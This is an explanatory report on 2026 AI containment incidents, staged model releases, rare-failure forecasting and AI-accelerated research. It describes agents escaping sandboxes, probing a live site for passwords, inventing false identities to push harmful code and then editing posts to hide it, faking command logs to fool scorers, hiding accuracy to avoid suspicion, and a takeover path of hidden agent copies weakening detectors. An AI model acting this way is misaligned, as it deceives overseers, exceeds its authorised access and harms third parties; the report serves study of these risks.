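In October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents behave when a task is impossible. It told agents, which it said ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to obtain the answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 of them then probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath test, for administrators' passwords and private records, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on a report by BleepingComputer.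 When the experimenters moved the agents to a local copy of the site, some recognised the substitution and found their way back to the real one. Epoch could not confirm which model the agents used.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on simulated hacking challenges and deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Seven models made 122 attempts at the challenges. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

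Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from one long line of activity.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project, invented several people, and used these false identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm in this or any other case, but said that in several cases alert people, rather than any technical barrier, had narrowly prevented it.

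AISI also found that some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI couldn't establish when the agents knew that their targets were real.

### Open doors and broken walls

A model can reach the internet because someone misconfigured the test or because the model defeated a barrier, and the two cases are evidence for different things. A misconfiguration is evidence about the people running the test and about how the model behaves once it is outside, but we learn very little from it about whether a correctly configured barrier would have held.

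| Case | What separated the system from the internet | How it got out | When the testers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview snapshot | A restricted environment | It defeated the barrier, as instructed | When the model emailed a researcher |
| OpenAI's agents in July | A restricted environment with a useful service inside it | They defeated the barrier without permission | Eleven days after the agents got out, though earlier alarms had sounded |
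| Anthropic's three incidents of July | Nothing, by mistake | Through the open connection | Up to three months later |
| AISI's agents | Nothing, on purpose | Through the permitted connection | Within about three days |

Only the first two cases are evidence that a model can get past a barrier its testers trusted. Others have followed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the escape of 20 September, after which OpenAI paused its training, began in a restricted environment and that the kill switch failed. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that tried to make its own connection after its permitted one broke down.

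Nobody knows how many other losses of control there have been. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to the state's attorney general that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer. The company replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has yet examined the claim, and many of the incidents may have been trivial.

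The times in the last column are at least as worrying as the escapes. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but didn't know what was in them, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. AISI responded fastest, stopping all its runs within an hour of the alarm, but its agents had already been contacting strangers for days. Without prompt monitoring, nobody will be there to respond if containment fails. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false.

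### Why the harm stayed small

The harm was limited mostly for reasons other than containment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had got through the barrier and were still gaining access on 12 July, when many of their runs ended for reasons METR could not discover. Hugging Face shut them out the next day. At AISI, the last safeguard was a volunteer who didn't trust a piece of code.

The systems' aims mattered more. As far as investigators can tell, each of these models was trying to complete a task or get a good score, which didn't require destroying anything. They had no reason to cause large-scale harm, even though they had considerable ability and an opportunity that containment should have removed. A system that wanted lasting power could have used the same access very differently. Even so, nothing in the record suggests that these models could have caused irreversible harm if they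 had tried, since that would take far more than breaking into a company's servers.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the distance is shrinking fast. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay, she writes that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She describes a possible path:

1. Agents keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.
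2. They draw newer and more capable models into the group and weaken the systems that might detect it.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same models, which could then seize power by force.

She expects leading models to be capable of the first step within about six months. The "50%" is a feeling, not a measurement. The later steps require people to keep handing over control for a long time without noticing anything wrong. The July agents made little effort to hide from people.

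But the incident partly supports her first two steps. The agents got administrator access inside OpenAI and looked for ways to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent made the record show one command while it ran another. METR saw only small trials of this, intended to fool the automatic scorer. The same trick would also mislead a human reader, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful uses.

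Testing looks more dangerous than ordinary use, at least for the models of 2026, because testers switch off a model's safeguards, give it hard or impossible tasks, and tell it to attack. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it supplies with ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems in an ExploitGym test. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. A developer that keeps testing a worrying model in the laboratory may therefore be choosing the riskier setting, unless the laboratory is much better sealed than these were.

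Stronger containment is possible. None of these systems escaped from a machine with no connection to anything else, and one reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't simply unplugged the internet. One reason is that testers would have to load all the software beforehand and give every agent its own separate machine, which would be inconvenient and, with tens of thousands of agents, expensive. Another is that Lahav and AISI both argue that the best test of some hacking skills may involve controlled access to a realistic online environment. For a system that might cause irreversible harm, the extra expense and the loss of realism seem worth accepting.

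Even a system disconnected from the network could escape by persuading the people who read its output, a risk that worried Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. There is little evidence on this. A maintainer saw through the false identities that Mythos 5 had invented, but that maintainer was a stranger with good reason to be suspicious of unfamiliar code. A developer's own staff, who talk to the system every day and hope it will succeed, might be easier to persuade.

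## Does releasing a system in stages reduce the danger?

In a staged release, a developer widens access one step at a time and reviews the results of each step before taking the next. This is meant to reveal any serious fault while few people have access and the developer can still hold the system back.

### What each stage can reveal

The first stage is usually internal use, which can expose faults that cannot appear in an artificial test. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that while Anthropic's staff were using early versions of Mythos Preview, the model used a forbidden method to get the answer to an estimation question, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. In another case, it searched running programs for login details to messaging services and code repositories. A sealed test might not have contained any such details.

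The next stage is testing by outsiders, who don't share the developer's assumptions and have less to lose if the release is late. For example, AISI's simulated supply-chain attack exposed behavior in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test of forbidden targets had not.

Selected partners then use the model on their own systems for weeks or months. The developer learns how often the model is wrong in ordinary use and whether its safeguards obstruct legitimate work. It also learns how well other people cope with the model's output, which laboratory tests can't show.

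The public stage adds users whom nobody has selected, including attackers, and far more queries. A typical test set has hundreds or thousands, while models in public use handle billions a day.

### What a clean stage proves

Suppose a stage ends without a single failure. To see how much this proves, assume that the model fails with the same probability *p* at every use, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so we can look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

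1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.03%. If people then use the model a million times a day, it could still fail about 300 times a day, though the true number may be much smaller, or zero.

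Three hundred rude answers a day would hardly matter, but if a failure could be irreversible, a developer would want to expect fewer than one in the whole period of use. At a million uses a day for a year, the failure rate would have to be below one in 365 million, and establishing that would take about 1.1 billion clean trials. In general, the developer needs three times as many clean trials as there will be uses afterward. Since each stage is normally smaller than the next, a clean record can't provide that assurance by itself. The developer needs another reason to believe the worst failures won't happen, such as good evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause them.

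Trials without failures can also be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose 50 partners each run 200 tasks without a failure, but whether the model fails depends mostly on how each customer has set it up. The developer then has something closer to 50 trials than 10,000, and about 6% of later customers could still have a set-up that goes wrong.

The bound also assumes that later uses will resemble the earlier ones, which is unlikely when a developer picks its partners because it trusts them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one public request in a thousand comes from an attacker and that one attack in ten works. The model will then fail 100 times in every million requests. The partners would never have seen this kind of failure, so a longer stage would have lowered the bound without making it more accurate. Attackers also copy one another, so the failure rate can jump within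 days after someone posts a trick that works.

The bound also fails if the model's behavior changes. Its developer might retrain it, a customer might connect it to new tools, or it might have behaved well only while it could tell it was being tested.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this in a small test and used it to predict failures in a large release. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

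A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a particular bad behavior. If a model answers a request for a poison recipe once in 10,000 tries, the elicitation probability is one in 10,000, and a single test would nearly always make the model look safe. In a large release, much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

These extremes grow in a fairly regular way. Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and look at the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, this score rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the size of the release.

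In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same fraction. In this made-up example it shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (about 0.2%) | Forecast |
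| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (about 1.7%) | Forecast |

If the developer tried each of the first 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly see no failure. But among 100,000 queries, it should expect one that causes a failure about once in every 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. In most of these experiments they calculated the chance of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation than asking the same question thousands of times. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. Across their main tests of the worst single query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler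 method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of just the highest.

They also tried to forecast misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to be a medical or sales assistant with a certain personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On average, their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, in the cases a developer would care about most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice likely.

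A factor of ten is a large error in most engineering, but a forecast with that error is still far better than assuming that nothing will happen because a test found no failures. The method suits staged release, because a developer can make a new forecast at every stage. Jones and colleagues also suggest using it to monitor a model after release.

The tests covered releases at most a thousand times as large as the sample, with both drawn from the same kind of queries. They did not include attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or customers who find new uses for it. The method therefore helps with scale but does almost nothing about changes in how people behave. It also requires somebody to name the bad behavior in advance.

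### GPT-2 and the harm that did not appear

The first well-known staged release was of GPT-2, a model that now seems very weak. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. The company began publishing larger versions in May and published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared, and similar models were available elsewhere.

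Some people conclude that OpenAI exaggerated the danger, perhaps for publicity. Others think it took a sensible precaution when nobody knew what such a model would do. The outcome fits both views, so it can't show which is right, and the same problem arose with the moratorium on recombinant DNA. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, said at the time that the staged release was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

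OpenAI learned something from the delay, because wide misuse of a smaller version would have been a good reason to hold back the larger one. But each stage released a different model, so OpenAI had to assume that the full model would behave like the smaller ones. A developer also can't take back a model it has published for download, because people can keep their copies. Later developers mostly kept their models on their own servers instead and gradually added users, which lets the developer cut off access when something goes wrong.

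### Giving defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would release Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Its reason was more concrete than OpenAI's in 2019. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan for eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Meanwhile, it would test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

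Anthropic reported in May that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October it reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these were serious. Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher, because its figures come from a survey of only some partners. 33 partners replied, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

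A flaw that somebody has found but not repaired protects nobody, and the repairs are harder to count.

| What the figures cover | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's own work on Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, by late May | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| Verified flaws from partners and Anthropic's scans, as announced in October | About 134,500 | Over 9,300 patches (about 7%) |
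| Everything on Anthropic's public list of open-source findings, by 2 November | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |

The last row comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which the security researcher Patrick Garrity calls the result "a staggering failure". Between September and November, the list gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 repairs. But the list covers only open-source software, and many of its entries are unconfirmed. It probably misses some repairs, since Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work, more than twice the number the list marks as fixed.

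The rows differ mainly because of who has to make the repairs. Mozilla's engineers are paid to repair Firefox and can start the same day. Much open-source software depends on volunteers, and in May some of them asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Companies that used an ordinary public model to check their own code repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

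Many of the reports also waste the volunteers' time. By late May Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked findings, at the maintainers' request. In October it launched a scanning service that leaves the checking to the projects that sign up. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from this service, accepted six as minor flaws and had not yet judged the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

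In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding Mythos did less to keep the flaws from attackers than Anthropic implied. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws, but says they are worse at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. The Firefox figures support the claim about working attacks, though they come from Anthropic.

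Only two of Garrity's 442 flaws are known to have led to real attacks. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that the repairs came in time, which was the purpose of the project.

### How much a head start is worth

Staged release can help even if defenders repair only some flaws, because partial repairs make some attacks harder. Advanced attacks often have to combine several flaws to take over a computer. If an attack needs three flaws and defenders have repaired half of all such flaws at random, only one combination in eight still works (0.5³). But when one flaw is enough, defenders have to find nearly all of them. If a system has ten such flaws and each has a 90% chance of being repaired, the chance that all ten are repaired is only 35%.

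Users also have to install the fixes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft issued more than 1,400 security fixes at once in October, compared with nearly 1,000 in September and perhaps 100 in a normal month. Microsoft credited AI with finding so many flaws. A successful head start lets a software maker produce fixes like these, but administrators at every company that uses the software then have to test and install them. Until they do, the published fixes help attackers work out where the flaws are.

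Partners need a long head start for all this, and Anthropic gave them a fairly short one. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. Six days later it announced "swift progress" and said it planned to release models of similar ability to all its customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The announcement came 51 days after Glasswing began, while the software industry usually allows 90 days to repair a single flaw before making it public. Anthropic had always said that wider release would depend on its safeguards, so it wasn't breaking a promise, but the restricted stage was too short for most of the repairs.

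A cautious developer can't extend the head start indefinitely, because rivals may not wait. Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon. If a rival releases one without good safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, so the first company's restraint protects people only until then. The value of a restricted stage therefore depends heavily on the length of that delay.

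OpenAI also gained time by preparing defenders with a weaker model. On 10 August, three days after announcing that Astra would be delayed, it gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). They could then start looking for flaws before anyone outside OpenAI had Astra, the stronger model.

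This works for software because engineers can repair a flaw once they know about it. For other dangers, a few weeks' warning may help much less. If the first general system could help design a new disease, early access might help vaccine makers and the firms that screen DNA orders, but nobody can immunize a population as quickly as engineers can patch software. Defenders also can't use the extra time to prepare for a danger that nobody has noticed.

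### Giving different people different abilities

A developer can also release a model while restricting its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI released Astra in September but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, once it was confident that the benefits for defence were worth the risk.

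Everyone else got a version trained to refuse such requests. In tests that used tricks to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. About one request in twelve still succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would probably succeed within eight attempts, so OpenAI also needs to detect and block people who keep trying. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for an attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

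In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three levels of access, and it published a test of how much difference they make. The test had 50 hacking tasks for Claude Opus 5.5:

- Ordinary customers got nowhere, because the safeguards blocked every task at the first request.
- At the Defense level, for work such as investigating break-ins, they blocked 46 of the 50.
- At the Red Team level, for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, they blocked none. The model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards at all.

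The third level, Specialized, has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

At the Red Team level, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on vetting. An approved company may have a dishonest employee, or a thief may steal its login. Anthropic requires secure logins for this reason, but each new customer adds another way for someone to gain access and misuse the system. The developers also have a financial motive to approve customers. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards security work as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI also decides when it is safe to expand access.

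### Models that stay inside the company

Developers don't always reach the later stages. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling the user what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

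This is how the first stage should work, since OpenAI found a fault and customers never got the model. But the trade-off will probably return. Customers pay for agents that keep going when they meet an obstacle, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were very persistent. A developer that trains for persistence has to teach the model which obstacles not to overcome.

Anthropic's "Model 2" is a harder case because the company used it internally but said in its August risk report that it had no plans to release it. The report described Model 2 as noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and as one of many exploratory versions that Anthropic trains and never intends to sell. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used both models "heavily" for programming, long independent tasks and generating data. On a test of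 how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, as TheZvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He suggests several good reasons for not releasing Model 2. It might be too specialised or too dangerous, or it might help rivals catch up.

Whatever the reason, the decision protected the public from misuse of Model 2 but did little about misalignment. Developers usually give a model first to the people they trust most, which makes sense if the main worry is misuse. The first stage may be the most dangerous if the main worry is misalignment, because inside the company a model may work on the code that trains its successor or the software that monitors other models. Most customers have no work nearly as important to give it. Data it generates may also shape later models, which the company may then release.

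Anthropic seems to accept much of this. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson said in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", when some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly warning that unreleased models were too dangerous.

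Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some people inside the two companies have nonetheless discussed keeping future leading models for internal use only. This would keep the models away from criminals, unless somebody stole them, but outsiders could not find faults that insiders had missed, and defenders would get no head start. A compromise under discussion is to offer the models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical products, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

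A better answer to the objection is to divide internal use into stages too. OpenAI did something similar in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic delayed the start of training for a recent model so it could strengthen security first. A developer could go further by starting each new model on minor tasks, with no power to change anything important, and letting it work on training code and monitoring systems only after outside testers had examined it. The developer would then go without the model's help on its most valuable research for weeks or months, while rivals might be using their own models.

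## How much time does a first system leave before stronger ones arrive?

A harmless first system helps only if people can act on what they learn from it before a stronger one exists. Someone has to notice the lesson, persuade others that it is real, and then change a design, a safeguard or a law. After Paul Berg's letter in the 1970s, biologists took about seven months to hold the Asilomar conference and roughly two years to get formal rules, and they put off the riskiest experiments in the meantime. AI companies have mostly kept building stronger models while studying the ones they have.

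### Three clocks

A stronger system can come from the same developer, a rival, or someone who publishes a model for anyone to download and run.

The developer of a system often follows it with a stronger one very quickly. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model six days before it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If a first general system appeared in a series like that, its successor could be finished before outsiders had heard of either. Outsiders don't know how much more capable each of these models was than the last, though, and some of the gains may have been small.

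Anthropic and the UK's AISI both estimate that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every four months, which gives some idea of the pace of progress. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models are now past that point. The tasks are mostly software work with a clear right answer, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

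Rivals take somewhat longer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his estimate of his own company's lead, but it is consistent with the gap of a few months that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

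Open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones on general tests. On hacking tasks, AISI put the gap at four to seven months for two Chinese open models. Two models are a small sample, and developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, which makes the gap look shorter than it is. Such comparisons also usually start from the closed model's release. If its developer had already been using it for four months, an open equivalent would arrive about eight months after the first system existed.

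The time available depends on what people need to do. If a first system shows that some training method produces deception, its developer only has to drop the method before the next training run. If customers can misuse one of the system's abilities, the developer can restrict access, but that protects people only until a rival offers the same ability without restrictions. Hospitals that need better defences have to improve them before criminals can download a similar model.

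### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, for selected organisations only. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. That is 63 days:

- 23 days remained in April, May had 31, and nine days of June had passed.
- If task length doubles every four months (about 122 days), it grows by a factor of 2^(63/122), or about 1.43, in that time.

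If the trend held, the best systems could handle tasks about 40% longer by the time the public had a model of this class. Sixty-three days is less than a third of the time between Berg's letter and the Asilomar conference.

If Anthropic held Mythos back from February, as Amodei wrote, it had about four months to study the model before the public release, while the rest of the world had only the last two of those months.

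This example covers only one pair of models. Fable 5 also came with safeguards, so its release did not give every customer the full abilities of Mythos. A temporary suspension later interrupted access to Fable 5. A suspension can regain some time, but only if the model runs on machines its developer controls.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All these intervals could shrink if AI does more of the work of building AI. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

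*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran. An agent can run for eight hours and produce something a researcher throws away. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning.

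Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But these figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Even a huge gain in one part of research may add little to overall progress. Suppose researchers spend half their time programming and half on other work, such as deciding what to try, and every advance needs a fixed amount of each. If programming became instant, they could at most double their output. A reader gave this example in a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, who tried to infer Anthropic's research speed from the amount of code it produces. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. In practice, researchers who can program very quickly may change how they work, running many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

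A better approach is to look at how fast the models themselves are improving. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but with much less confidence. If that is right, the pace without AI would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level.

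Other estimates for Anthropic vary widely:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Significant, but less than 2 |
| Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR, using Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under different ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
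| Anthropic's staff, asked about their own productivity | About 12 |

The fourth and fifth rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR gave the staff's answers very little weight because they came from quick polls on Slack, and because a faster employee doesn't make a whole company faster by the same amount. In May it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons, including the small number of people asked. The 1.9 figure is higher than 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Public models alone would have given less reason to believe in any acceleration.

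METR's estimate also has weaknesses, some of which METR acknowledged, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers can't check the conclusion. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, but it weakens the demonstration view, because the developer of a first general system may have good reasons to keep secret what others need to learn from it.

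### When faster research feeds on itself

Doubling the pace of research would shorten a two-year gap between a first general system and a far stronger one to one year. The gap could become much shorter if each new model speeds up research further.

Whether this happens depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose each step needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, and the first takes 12 months.

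- If each model makes research 1.3 times as fast as its predecessor did, the second step takes 12 × 1.5 / 1.3, or about 13.8 months, and the third about 16. Progress slows down.
- If each model doubles the speed, the second step takes 9 months and the third 6.75. Added up forever, the steps would come to 48 months, so something else, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would have to stop the process.

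The feedback sustains itself if the speed-up divided by the growth in difficulty is above 1, and dies away if that ratio is below 1. The ratio is much like *k* in Fermi's pile. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining.

METR's finding two months later doesn't contradict them, because AI may have doubled the pace of research once without the next model being able to double it again. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It also found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible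 bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it starts from a number that could be 1.3 or 3 and assumes that improvements won't get much harder to find. Still, METR's result makes a long interval before stronger systems arrive less likely than it seemed a year earlier.

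Most of the experts in the best-known surveys expected a longer interval. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of them to assume that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human at most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. In 2022, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question about the same two periods and got medians of 10% and 60%. It started from a more demanding assumption, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked about machines vastly better than people at all professions.

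The experts gave these answers before AI did much AI research, which makes them weak evidence about 2026. The answers also leave a large gap between two years and thirty. Even if the experts were right, a one-in-ten chance of a far stronger system within two years is high enough to plan for.

### A warning that people could not agree on

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its work a great deal, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its best guess was slightly under twofold, and it suspected this was too high, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private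 report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, said that by her reading they had crossed it.

A developer can't measure its own research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so that difference matters less than the delay. METR published its review 113 days after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. If a first general system gives a warning of this kind, the next system may be ready while people are still arguing about whether it is a warning.

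### Do pauses buy time?

On 20 July 2026, after its agents had broken into its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. On 7 August it moved Astra into more secure environments, and by 28 August it was training the more powerful successor. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own incidents.

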